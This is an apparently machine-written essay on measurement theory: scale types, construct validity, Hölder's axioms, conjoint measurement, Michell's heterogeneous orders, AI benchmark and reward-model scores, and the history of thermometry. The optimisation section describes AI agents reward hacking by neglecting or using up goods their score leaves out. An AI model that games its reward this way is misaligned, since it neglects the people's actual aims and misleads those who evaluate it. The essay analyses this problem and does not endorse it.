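# Goods that cannot be measured in principle and goods that are only hard to measure

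## What it means to measure a good, and the ways measurement can fail

A good is anything worth having or respecting for its own sake, such as health, knowledge or fair treatment. People put numbers on some goods with little dispute. For example, doctors measure blood pressure, and schools count how many pupils can read. Other goods, such as dignity and a meaningful life, are often said to be impossible to express in numbers.

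The word "unmeasurable" covers two different situations. A good is unmeasurable in principle if no procedure, however expensive, could use a given kind of evidence to place it on a given kind of scale. A good is hard to measure if such a procedure is possible but is currently too expensive, takes too long, needs access that nobody has, or is too easy to game. Much confusion comes from not specifying the scale and the evidence. Someone who calls happiness unmeasurable may mean that it has no unit, or that questionnaires cannot detect it, and refuting one of these claims does not refute the other. The question is old in philosophy and psychology, and it now matters to engineers too, because developers train AI systems to increase a numerical score, and the training does not directly encourage anything the score leaves out.

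### Numbers and scales

To measure is to assign numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. This is the core of the most influential mathematical theory of measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes it. For example, if we lay two rods side by side, the one that sticks out gets the larger number. If we lay them end to end, the joined rod gets the sum of their numbers. Comparing rods therefore corresponds to "larger than", and joining them corresponds to "plus".

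Often only part of arithmetic has such a counterpart, and in 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much of it does. An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and any other numbers in the same order, such as the squares of these, would be equally correct. An interval scale also makes differences comparable. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is arbitrary, so ratios mean nothing. 60 degrees Celsius looks like twice 30, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

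Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the scheme to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that its users have never addressed criticisms as old as the scheme itself. It still works well for the narrower job of checking what conclusions a number supports. Suppose a survey asks people how satisfied they are from 1 to 7. Ann and Ben both answer 4, while Cara answers 2 and Dev answers 5. Ann and Ben have the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If we relabel the top three answers as 9, 10 and 11, the order stays the same, but Cara and Dev now have the higher average, 5.5 against 4. If the answers carry only order, we can rank the four people's satisfaction but not add it, so there is no fact about which pair is more satisfied on average.

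Whether ranking counts as measurement is partly a dispute about words. The physicist Norman Campbell thought that order alone did not justify the use of numbers, whereas Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning them. The type of scale available for an attribute can also depend on the test used. The scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but other tests allow a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out.

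### Proxies and valid measures

A measurement is a claim about an object, for instance that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1, with a probability of 68%. The "20" displayed on a laboratory balance describes the state of the balance, and inferring the object's mass from it requires assumptions about the balance and its surroundings.

Many goods cannot be measured directly, so people measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the good they care about. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems for testing AI models, is a typical case. Researchers who use it care about multi-step mathematical reasoning, but they count how many final answers match the answer key.

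A proxy has construct validity to the extent that it captures the attribute it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) set out the idea for cases where no available criterion fully defines that attribute. Suppose a test X is meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with sweating palms in students who have just heard that they failed an exam, 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X might instead measure academic ambition, but then it should also correlate with things like vocational aims and social class. If it does not, that explanation becomes less likely. Confidence in X grows when the theory of anxiety explains the correlations that are found and predicts none where none are found.

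Measuring a good takes more than consistent results. In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, Lange and Grünbaum (2023) distinguish reliability, which means getting the same score again under similar conditions, from validity, which requires that the intended attribute explain the score. For example, a tape measure can give very reliable measurements of head size, but head size is a poor measure of intelligence.

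Researchers often don't show that a test measures what it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Of those that defined what they were testing, 47.8% used a contested definition, for example of "harmlessness". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since checked whether 56 benchmarks agree with tests of the same thing and diverge from tests of other things. The review's figures show poor practice, but they are not evidence that reasoning or harmlessness lacks a scale, because counting careless tests can't distinguish an unmeasurable attribute from a neglected one.

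### Reasons a good might be unmeasurable in principle

A sceptic about well-being scales, Lange and Grünbaum observe, may hold that well-being is not the kind of thing one can measure. A more modest sceptic holds that nobody yet knows which theory of well-being is right, so nobody knows how to read the scores. Better theory could satisfy the modest sceptic. The stronger claim needs a reason why no progress would help, and at least five are on offer. (The division into five is a convenience. They come from literatures that do not share a vocabulary.)

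An attribute may have no quantitative structure. One mathematical proof can be deeper than another without being deeper by any particular amount, and three shallow proofs do not add up to a deep one. Measurement theorists have stated exact axioms that an attribute must satisfy before its differences can be compared and added. A good that fails them cannot be measured on an interval or ratio scale, however much evidence we collect, though it may still have an ordinal scale.

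Sometimes options cannot even be ordered. Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, give the example of studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher, where neither option seems at least as good as the other. Any two numbers can be ordered, so if the two careers cannot be, no assignment of a single number to each can represent how they compare, and a complete ordinal scale is impossible. Using several numbers for each option might still work. The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Is Well-being a Number?*, suggests that any numerical representation of one person's overall well-being would have to be a table of indicators, one for each dimension, and that every rule for merging them would be controversial. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Andersson and Hsieh apply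 it to values that have no common measure, and call options such as the two careers incomparable.

Some goods cannot be detected from a whole class of evidence, such as evidence about inner experience or final outcomes. Two women may feel equally content in their marriages even though one husband has deceived his wife for years. No questionnaire about their feelings, however refined, could reveal the difference, but a private detective could. Similarly, two guilty defendants may serve identical sentences, one after a fair trial and the other after a coin toss, and the prison register will look the same for both. In both cases, measurement is impossible with the same evidence, even on a finer scale, but may become possible with evidence of another kind.

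Pricing or scoring a good can also change it. Someone who pays a friend by the hour for company no longer gets quite what friends give. Cheating on a score, by contrast, changes the number but not the good. The risk of changing the good is a reason against measuring it openly when something is at stake, but a discreet observer might still learn a fair amount about the friendship.

Dignity raises another problem, because it may be a status rather than an amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Immanuel Kant's claim that human beings have no price, only a distinctive and incomparable worth. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that it is misleading even to speak of humanity's value, since what matters is its status. Citizenship is also a status. A registry can record who is a citizen, but no citizen is more of a citizen than another. If dignity is like citizenship, we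 can record whether someone has it but can't measure it on a scale.

### Obstacles that money or time could remove

Cost, delay, limited access and gaming can make a good hard to measure without making it unmeasurable in principle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a system that recommends content to users. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue. The quality of engagement and the diversity of content take more effort to measure, and the well-being of the community is extremely challenging to measure, though nothing in their example makes it impossible. The benefits of a preschool programme may take thirty years to show, long after the officials who had to decide on it have retired. Access is a problem when the evidence is in a sealed archive or in somebody else's head.

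*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an example of gaming. In 1989, to improve her own performance rating, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students in her geography classes the answers to statewide tests of basic skills, so scores could rise even if the students learned nothing.

A single good, such as well-being, can meet several of these obstacles along with some of the principled ones. Alexandrova compares a person's well-being to a stew, in which more of one ingredient is not always better and the right mixture depends on the person's history and identity. She accepts that this rules out a single scale for everyone. But she argues that unaccompanied refugee children in Europe by and large all need safety, sustenance and care, and that without these their well-being is very low, "and measurably so". She concludes that the well-being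 of a particular kind of person in a particular situation is measurable in principle, and treats whether current questionnaires succeed in measuring it as a separate question. Her argument is persuasive because she specifies each time whose well-being she means and in what sense it is measurable, but it depends on finding groups whose needs really are alike.

### What optimisation does to an unmeasured good

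An optimiser is any person, organisation or program that pushes some quantity as high as it can. Suppose effort goes into either a measured good m or an unmeasured good u, and welfare is √m + √u. The square roots express diminishing returns: the first unit of effort put into either good helps more than the tenth. With 10 units, an even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. An optimiser that responds only to m puts all 10 units into m and gets √10, or 3.16. It needs 20 units to reach 4.47. The same doubling holds for any amount of effort B, since splitting B evenly and putting 2B into m alone both yield √(2B).

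Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general result of this kind for AI agents. In their model, a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's actual aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent never puts more effort than it should into aspects of quality that the evaluation does not cover, and usually puts in less. The lopsided optimiser is the limiting case as λ approaches 1. The arithmetic below is for 10 units and an evaluation that weights m as heavily as the designer does.

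| λ | Effort on m | Effort on u | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| approaching 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Most of the loss comes late, when the score has displaced nearly every other motive. The size of the loss also depends on the square roots in the welfare formula. Neglecting u would cause no loss if welfare were m + u, but if welfare were zero whenever u was zero, the lopsided optimiser would produce no welfare at any budget.

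Holmstrom and Milgrom study that harsher case with a home contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail are essential but can't be measured, while punctuality can. They prove that, among contracts that pay in proportion to the measured result, the best is a flat wage with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would draw all the contractor's attention away from courtesy and detail. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus, and that attention to one task comes at the expense of the other.

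The outcome can be even worse if the optimiser can use up u to get more m. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when optimisation of an incomplete proxy settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also show that welfare falls without limit under certain conditions, one of which is that at least one missing attribute has a sufficiently low minimum. In their recommendation example, welfare rises for a while, levels off and then drops, whichever two of the four attributes the designers reward.

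None of these models depends on why u has no measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom represent an unmeasurable activity as one whose measurement error has infinite variance, which makes it the extreme case of being hard to measure. Wang and Huang take it as an axiom that any evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than matter. But the reason matters when choosing a remedy. If u is only hard to measure, research into measuring it is worthwhile. In the example with 10 units, an accurate measure of u is worth having if it uses fewer than 5 units, because an even split of the remainder still beats 3.16. If no evidence available to the optimiser could ever reveal u, that research is wasted, and it makes more sense to weaken the reward for m or to limit by rule what the optimiser may do. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a future in which powerful systems pursue whatever is easiest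 to measure. The extent to which better measurement could help depends on which goods are only hard to measure and which cannot be measured at all.

Truth, understanding, legitimacy and long-run wellbeing are useful test cases. Each has a familiar proxy: answers that a judge marks correct for truth, exam results for understanding, approval ratings for legitimacy, and satisfaction surveys for long-run wellbeing. For each good, one can ask what kind of scale it could have and what evidence would be needed to measure it.

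## When an attribute has quantitative structure

Anyone who can rank a list of items can also number them on an ordinal scale. Rizza (2025) describes a method in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*. The first item gets any number, say 1. An item preferred to it gets a higher number, such as 1.5, and an item that falls between the two gets their average, 1.25. An interval or ratio scale requires more structure, which mathematicians have specified exactly. A good that lacks this structure cannot be measured on those scales even in principle, whatever the evidence.

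### Adding lengths

The German mathematician Otto Hölder stated the classic conditions in 1901, and Michell and Ernst (1996), in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*, translated them into English. For lengths, where adding means laying rods end to end, they come to this:

1. Any two lengths are equal, or one is greater.
2. For every length there is a smaller one.
3. Any two lengths have a sum, which is greater than either.
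4. If one length is less than another, some third length makes up the difference.
5. Grouping makes no difference. Joining a and b and then adding c gives the same length as adding the joined b and c to a.
6. There are no gaps. If we split all lengths into a lower and an upper group, some length marks the boundary.

We get numbers, which appear nowhere in the list, by counting copies. Suppose ten copies of a rod r, laid end to end, reach further than 36 copies of a unit rod u but not as far as 37. Then r is between 3.6 and 3.7 units long, and using a hundred copies would narrow the range to a hundredth of a unit. The sixth condition implies that enough copies of any rod, however short, will extend past any other rod, so the counting always gives an answer. Hölder proved that the counts converge on one positive number for each length, and that the number for two joined rods is the sum of their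 numbers. Only the choice of u is arbitrary, so length is measured on a ratio scale.

No real collection of rods satisfies all six conditions, since they require infinitely many lengths. In 1951 the philosopher Patrick Suppes objected in *A set of independent axioms* that this was too demanding. The masses of some set of objects might all be whole multiples of one unit, and we could still measure them. Suppes and others later built the representational theory of measurement, which replaces Hölder's single list with a different list of axioms for each type of scale. Its theorems typically prove that matching numbers exist if the relations among things obey the axioms, and then prove how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers, which fixes the type of scale.

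Rods are an easy case because we can join them end to end. Temperatures do not add in this way, since pouring water at 40 degrees into water at 20 degrees does not make water at 60. Physicists instead measure temperature through its lawful connection with other quantities, such as the volume of mercury. In the 1940 report of a British committee on the measurement of sensation, Norman Campbell argued that psychologists could use neither method. Nobody can lay sensations end to end, and Campbell thought that psychology had found no laws general enough to allow indirect measurement.

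### Measuring without adding

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that an attribute can have quantitative structure, and that we can find it, even if there is no way to join its instances. Their method, conjoint measurement, requires two factors that jointly affect an outcome, but uses only the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. Someone who could only tell which of two volumes was larger could construct scales for both temperature and pressure by trying enough combinations of the two. The method works even though the gas law divides temperature by pressure, because taking logarithms turns division into subtraction and leaves the order of the volumes unchanged.

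Suppose the first factor has levels a, b and c, and the second has levels x, y and z. We write (a,y) for the outcome when the first factor is at a and the second is at y. The factors are additive if we can assign a number f to each level of the first and a number g to each level of the second so that ordering the nine outcomes by f + g gives the ranking we observe. Additivity has two consequences that we can check from rankings alone. Single cancellation means that the levels of the first factor rank in the same order whichever level the second is at, and vice versa. Double cancellation means that if (a,y) ranks at least as high as (b,x), and (b,z) at least as high as (c,y), then (a,z) ranks at least as high as (c,x).

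To see why additivity implies double cancellation, write the two premises as sums:

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x)

f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y)

Adding the left sides and the right sides puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides of the inequality. Cancel them, and what remains is

f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x),

which is the required conclusion. The following ranks, where 9 is the highest outcome, satisfy single cancellation but violate double cancellation.

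| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| c | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Here (a,y) outranks (b,x), 3 to 2, so the step from x to y adds more than the step from a to b. Similarly, (b,z) outranks (c,y), 8 to 7, so the step from y to z adds more than the step from b to c. If steps add up, going from x to z should add more than going from a to c, and (a,z) should outrank (c,x). But (a,z) ranks only 4 and (c,x) ranks 6. No choice of numbers for the steps can produce this ranking, because the argument uses only the order of the ranks. If we swap the 4 and the 6, we can set a, b, c to 0, 1, 2.5 and x, y, z to 0, 2, 4, and the sums reproduce all nine ranks.

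One small table that passes is weak evidence of quantity. Several studies of attitude scales used only six statements and reported that the data passed, but a random ordering would have passed about 59% of the time. A later study used eight statements and found violations. Larger tables test more, since a five-by-five table contains 100 separate instances of double cancellation. Luce and Tukey's theorem also assumes that a change in one factor can always offset a change in the other and that no difference is infinitely larger than another, and no finite table can verify these assumptions directly. If these assumptions and the cancellation conditions hold, f and g are interval scales.

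A failure also shows only that these two factors do not combine additively to produce this outcome. For example, sugar and lemon juice can both be measured in grams, but the taste of lemonade fails even single cancellation, because the best amount of sugar depends on the amount of juice. Researchers can then look for a different rule of combination. Rizza describes a proposal from studies of rats solving problems, in which performance depends on the sum of hunger and reward, multiplied by prior learning. Measurement theorists have axioms for that rule as well.

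Error makes the axioms hard to test, because they concern the true order of the outcomes and researchers see only a sample. Suppose students at one level of ability answer a question correctly 62% of the time, and students at another level answer an easier question correctly 60% of the time. With 100 answers in each cell, the observed order will be wrong in more than a third of samples. A strict test will therefore reject some attributes that are quantitative, while a test that tolerates small violations may accept some that are not. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a Bayesian method that estimates the true chances of a correct answer under the axioms' restrictions, and applied it to a reading test whose designers intended it to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited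 samples* examines such checks with 250 and 1,000 test-takers, and notes that researchers often assume interval scales but rarely verify them.

### The quantity objection

Some critics think such tests are irrelevant to mental attributes, which they consider ordinal by nature. The dispute began with Gustav Fechner, a physicist by training, who announced in 1860 that he could measure the intensity of sensations. His unit was the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. If a listener notices a sound getting louder only when its physical intensity rises by 10%, ten noticeable steps multiply the intensity by about 2.6, and twenty by about 6.7. Fechner assumed that every step adds the same amount of sensation. Sensation would then increase with the logarithm of the stimulus, a relation now known as Fechner's law.

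Critics attacked the assumption of equal steps. The French mathematician Jules Tannery pointed out that if an object in your hand gets steadily hotter, the feeling of heat turns into pain, so the later steps add something different in kind from the earlier ones. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries went further and denied that comparing two increments of sensation means anything. He found it "simply unfathomable" that one pain might be exactly ten times as strong as another. If someone had insisted that the comparison was difficult but possible in principle, he would have given the same answer he would give someone trying to find out what length equals a second.

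Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, distinguishes several things such critics might mean. He first sets aside two complaints about our methods rather than the attribute. One is that a particular questionnaire does not give equal intervals, perhaps because its scores are a logarithm of real happiness. This presupposes that happiness is quantitative, since a mere ranking has no logarithm. The other, which Campbell made, is that measuring requires some physical way of joining things. Conjoint measurement has refuted this. The four remaining objections concern the attribute itself, and he calls them extensiveness, conceivability, homogeneity and causal bases.

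An attribute does not have to be extensive to be a quantity. An attribute is extensive if a thing's amount of it comes from the amounts in its parts, as a wall gets its mass from its bricks. Loudness is not extensive, because a loud sound does not contain several faint ones. Temperature and density are not extensive either, since half a cup of tea is as hot as the whole cup, but nobody doubts that they are quantities.

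The objection from causal bases is also weak. It holds that an attribute cannot be quantitative if different mechanisms produce its different degrees, as when different nerves carry warmth and pain. Larroulet Philippi replies that varied causes are common. One animal may be fitter than its rivals because it has longer legs and another because it has sharper sight, but this alone is not enough to conclude that fitness is not quantitative.

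Von Kries mainly argued that we cannot conceive of the degrees of a sensation adding up. Fechner evidently could, so this appeal to intuition won't persuade anyone who disagrees. Conjoint measurement also gives a meaning to equal increments of sensation, which von Kries thought had none. Listeners hear a tone in both ears, with the intensity in each ear set separately, and report only which of two combinations sounds louder. Two increases in the left ear count as equal if the same reduction in the right ear offsets each of them. Experiments in 1972 and 1983 found that loudness violated double cancellation, a condition this method requires. In 2005 Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce tested an equivalent condition that involves less redundancy, and found that it held. For loudness at least, researchers can investigate whether increments of sensation are comparable, and the later evidence favours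 Fechner's side, though the result for pain might be different.

The remaining requirement is homogeneity, meaning that an attribute must be the same kind of thing at every level. Larroulet Philippi accepts this, since increments of different kinds of thing could hardly be compared, but he objects that the early critics never said what homogeneity is. Tannery, for example, called heat and pain entirely different and allowed that the sensations in between differ less, but he didn't say how much difference is too much for homogeneity.

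### Michell's version

The psychologist Joel Michell has given homogeneity a more exact form. In *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, Michell (2012) describes attributes whose degrees have a real order although the differences between them are of different kinds. He calls this a heterogeneous order. In an example he takes from Kant, the concepts human, primate, mammal and vertebrate have a fixed order from more to less specific, but what separates humans from other primates is neither greater than, less than nor equal to what separates primates from other mammals. If he is right that such orders can exist, one thing can have more of an attribute than another without there being any amount by which it has more.

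Depression may come in degrees that can be ordered but lack quantitative structure. Suppose Finn is more depressed than Gus because Finn is more vulnerable to anxiety, and Eva is more depressed than Finn because she is more prone to suicidal thoughts. On Michell's view, there is no fact for us to discover about which gap is larger. Similarly, a harder question on a mathematics test usually requires a different skill, not just more of the skill needed for an easier one.

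Michell's own detailed example is a scale of functional independence for old people. It lists twelve activities, from climbing stairs to controlling the bowels, which people tend to lose in roughly that order. Someone who can do everything a neighbour can do, and one thing more, is more independent than the neighbour. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, and Michell sees no common quantity of independence that each reduces by some amount.

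If he is right about mental abilities, reporting which problems a pupil can solve would be more informative than reporting a score, and teaching that helps at one level might do nothing at another. Psychologists often estimate ability with item-response models, which relate the chance of a correct answer to a person's ability and a question's difficulty. A good fit to such a model would not prove him wrong, because a purely heterogeneous order, combined with occasional slips, could produce answers that fit it. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) accuses psychometrics of accepting that its attributes are quantitative without seriously testing the hypothesis, or even recognising that it is one.

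Larroulet Philippi makes three replies. The talk of stuff misleads, because gravitational force is a quantity and is not stuff either. The second reply is more damaging. Suppose Ida can climb stairs but not bathe alone, and Jon can bathe alone but not climb stairs. Neither can do everything the other can, so by Michell's definition neither is more independent, and they are not equal. Independence, so defined, is not even ordinal, because an ordinal scale has to rank everybody. (We could count activities instead, but then we would be treating each activity as worth the same.)

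His main reply is that Michell has described the wrong attribute. Michell identifies mathematical ability with the collection of skills that a test samples. Many psychologists, following Cronbach and Meehl, mean a hidden attribute that helps to cause those skills. A single, uniform cause can have many different kinds of effects. The claim that this attribute is quantitative is a hypothesis to test over years of research, and listing the differences between its effects cannot refute it in advance.

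This seems right as a defence of a research programme, but it is less reassuring about goods. An old woman who wants to stay independent wants to climb her stairs and take her own bath. If researchers found a single quantitative cause behind all twelve activities, perhaps some form of frailty, measuring it would help them predict her losses, but not judge whether being unable to climb the stairs is worse for her than being unable to bathe herself. Where we value the collection itself, Michell's argument still holds despite the reply, and the problem of Ida and Jon remains.

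### What optimists still have to show

Larroulet Philippi says that optimists who postulate a hidden quantity must state exactly how it relates to what they observe, so that the data could prove them wrong. His model is the work of the seismologist Charles Richter. Before Richter, scales of earthquake size combined effects as different as frightened people, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, the kind of mixture that Michell distrusts. In 1935 Richter proposed a magnitude that would account for the largest swing recorded by one type of seismometer, after allowing for distance and other influences. His proposal predicted that stations in different places would assign the same earthquake the same magnitude, and that the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes would be the same at every distance. It passed these tests, but Richter's numbers held only for Southern California. Extending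 them led to discoveries that exposed faults in the scales and prompted better ones.

The Lexile programme, which measures reading ability, has made comparably exact claims. It calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. Its model then predicts that the ratio between two readers' odds of answering correctly is the same for every question. If one reader gets an easy question right four-fifths of the time and another two-thirds of the time, their odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, a ratio of two. On a question that the better reader gets right half the time, the other should succeed a third of the time, which again gives a ratio of two. If the weaker reader succeeded only a fifth of the time, the ratio would be four, which would be evidence against the model.

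Larroulet Philippi praises the form of this programme but does not claim that it has succeeded. When Andrew Kyngdon checked Lexile data against the cancellation conditions in 2011, the data satisfied them only after a rearrangement that contradicted the programme's own difficulty values. Programmes of this kind are also rare. Methodologists complain that researchers mostly apply ready-made questionnaires and statistical models with little theory of the attribute, and that the results seldom lead anyone to revise a theory. Larroulet Philippi concludes that, to the extent that these methodologists are right, there is no good reason for optimism about measuring human attributes, even though no argument has shown that such measurement is impossible.

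### What the criteria demand of AI scores

A benchmark score is a valid count of correct answers, and 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40. Treating the score as an amount of capability is a much stronger claim. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes to bring AI evaluation under the representational theory, starting from the relation "is at least as capable as" between systems. The axioms that this relation satisfies would determine which scale, if any, is justified for the scores. If capability means a list of tasks, even an ordering is in doubt, because one model may write better proofs while another plans better, and then neither ranks above the other, as with Ida and Jon.

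For claims about differences, such as that one upgrade improved reasoning twice as much as another, evaluators could run the conjoint test directly, with models as the rows and groups of questions as the columns. They have an advantage over psychologists. A tester can reset a fixed model and give it thousands of fresh questions without tiring it, which greatly reduces the sampling error that spoils the test with people. (Systems that keep learning while in use are harder, as Perrier points out.)

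*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) considers the objection that difficulty works so differently in humans and AI that a common scale is wishful thinking. In conjoint measurement terms, the objection is that single cancellation fails. If people find one set of questions easier than another, and models find it harder, the order of difficulty depends on who is answering, and no additive scale can include both people and models. Restricting the scale to questions whose order of difficulty is the same for both might solve this, but the scale would cover less.

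Safety scores also often need more than order. Suppose one chatbot causes severity-3 harms in 10 of every 1,000 conversations, and a second causes severity-1 harms in 40 of every 1,000. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 30 for the first and 40 for the second, so the second looks worse. But if the severities only record order, we can relabel the 3 as 10, and the first then looks worse, at 100 against 40. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined whether existing benchmarks justify treating their severity scales as more than ordinal, and found rating schemes that rested on hidden value judgments.

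A score can be useful without meeting Hölder's standard. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a spectrum from representational measurement, as in physics, to pragmatic measurement, in which the procedure partly defines what it measures. A pragmatic score can support decisions as long as the procedure stays the same. But if developers let the test questions leak into the training data of a new version of a model, its score is no longer comparable with the old version's.

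Quantitative structure matters most for scores used as training targets, because training raises the average score, which is meaningful only if differences between scores are comparable. Developers often train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard method, the difference between two scores represents the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 4 to 1, and developers can check whether they do. Even a reward model that passes this check has a unit much like Fechner's, because it treats differences that people detect equally often as equal. If nine in ten raters reject one answer because of a spelling mistake, and nine in ten reject another because it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, both mistakes lower the score by the same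 number of points.

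## How temperature, hardness and colour came to be measured

Psychologists who hope to measure depression or reading ability on an interval scale often appeal to the history of physics. Larroulet Philippi cites one group who insist that "in no case" was an attribute "born quantitative". Learned people once denied that heat was a quantity, but cheap thermometers now measure temperature. On this view, the attributes people called unmeasurable had only not been measured yet. Temperature, hardness and colour all began as qualities people saw or felt, but only temperature ended up with the single ratio scale that the argument would lead us to expect.

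### Temperature before there were degrees

Medieval followers of Aristotle objected in principle to measuring heat. They held that a quantity such as length grows when we add more of the same, whereas heat is a quality, and two warm bodies in contact do not make a hotter one. They concluded that each degree of heat was a separate quality, and that a warming body lost one and acquired another. They were right about the warm bodies, but temperature can be a quantity without being extensive, that is, without adding up when bodies are combined.

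The first instruments could not have shown whether temperature was measurable. In the early seventeenth century, experimenters trapped air in a glass ball above a tube of coloured liquid, and the air expanded when warm and pushed the liquid down. As the entry *Thermometer* in Charles Hutton's mathematical dictionary of the 1790s explains, the liquid also rose whenever atmospheric pressure did, so the instrument could not reliably show even which of two days was warmer. Around the middle of the seventeenth century, Florentine academicians introduced sealed tubes of alcohol, which atmospheric pressure did not affect. But the tubes had no common reference point, so nobody could compare a winter in Florence with one in London. Such instruments, called thermoscopes, could show that today was warmer than yesterday, but not by how much.

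Makers needed fixed points to compare thermometers. Robert Boyle proposed the freezing point of aniseed oil, and Edmond Halley the temperature deep underground. In 1701 Isaac Newton set melting snow at 0 and the human body at 12, which put boiling water at 34.

The boiling point of water varied too much to serve as a fixed point for thermometers. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells the story from *Inventing Temperature*, a history by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, who writes that fixed points that do not occur naturally "must be manufactured". In the 1770s even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in the boiling point they showed. Air pressure explained part of this. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also mattered. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air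 out, and the water then reached 112.2 degrees Celsius before it boiled explosively. De Luc and the chemist Henry Cavendish joined a Royal Society committee on the problem, which published its advice in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777). Cavendish proposed hanging the thermometer in the steam above the water, because steam keeps a steady temperature at a given pressure.

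### Checking a thermometer without a true one

Two fixed points on a temperature scale do not determine the readings between them. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on Chang's book, includes a table comparing three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

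All three thermometers put the baths in the same order, so they serve equally well as ordinal scales, but steps that are equal on one may be unequal on another. To choose among them, we would have to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and to find that out we would need a thermometer we already knew was accurate.

The Scottish chemist Joseph Black made the first real progress, around 1760, by distinguishing the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity. His *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* reworks an experiment of Fahrenheit's in round numbers. When water at 100 degrees is mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150, the mixture settles at 120, below the midpoint of 125. The water has gained 20 degrees and the mercury has lost 30. If the water starts at 150 and the mercury at 100, the mixture settles at 130, so the water loses 20 degrees and the mercury gains 30.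 Because the changes are in the ratio 2 to 3 both times, Black inferred that mercury needs only two-thirds as much heat as the same volume of water to warm by one degree. (The true figure is a little under half.) Three volumes of mercury should then balance two of water, and in Black's account they do give the midpoint.

That constant ratio depends on the size of the steps. If we relabel 150 as 170 and leave the other numbers alone, the order is preserved, but the changes become 20 and 50 in the first mixture and 40 and 30 in the second, so the ratio is no longer constant. Sherry, in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits Black's work with making it possible to tell thermometers, which register differences, from thermoscopes, which register only order.

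De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should have come to 40. By his calculations, a mercury thermometer would read 38.6, one filled with alcohol 33.7 and one filled with water 19.2. De Luc announced that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Settling the dispute required measuring how much heat water takes up at different temperatures, which required a trustworthy thermometer.

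In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a less demanding requirement, reasoning that if a type of thermometer is good, all thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass from Choisy-le-Roi showed 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass showed 354. Air thermometers met the requirement, since those filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. The test requires no theory of heat, only the principle that a real property cannot have two values in the same situation.

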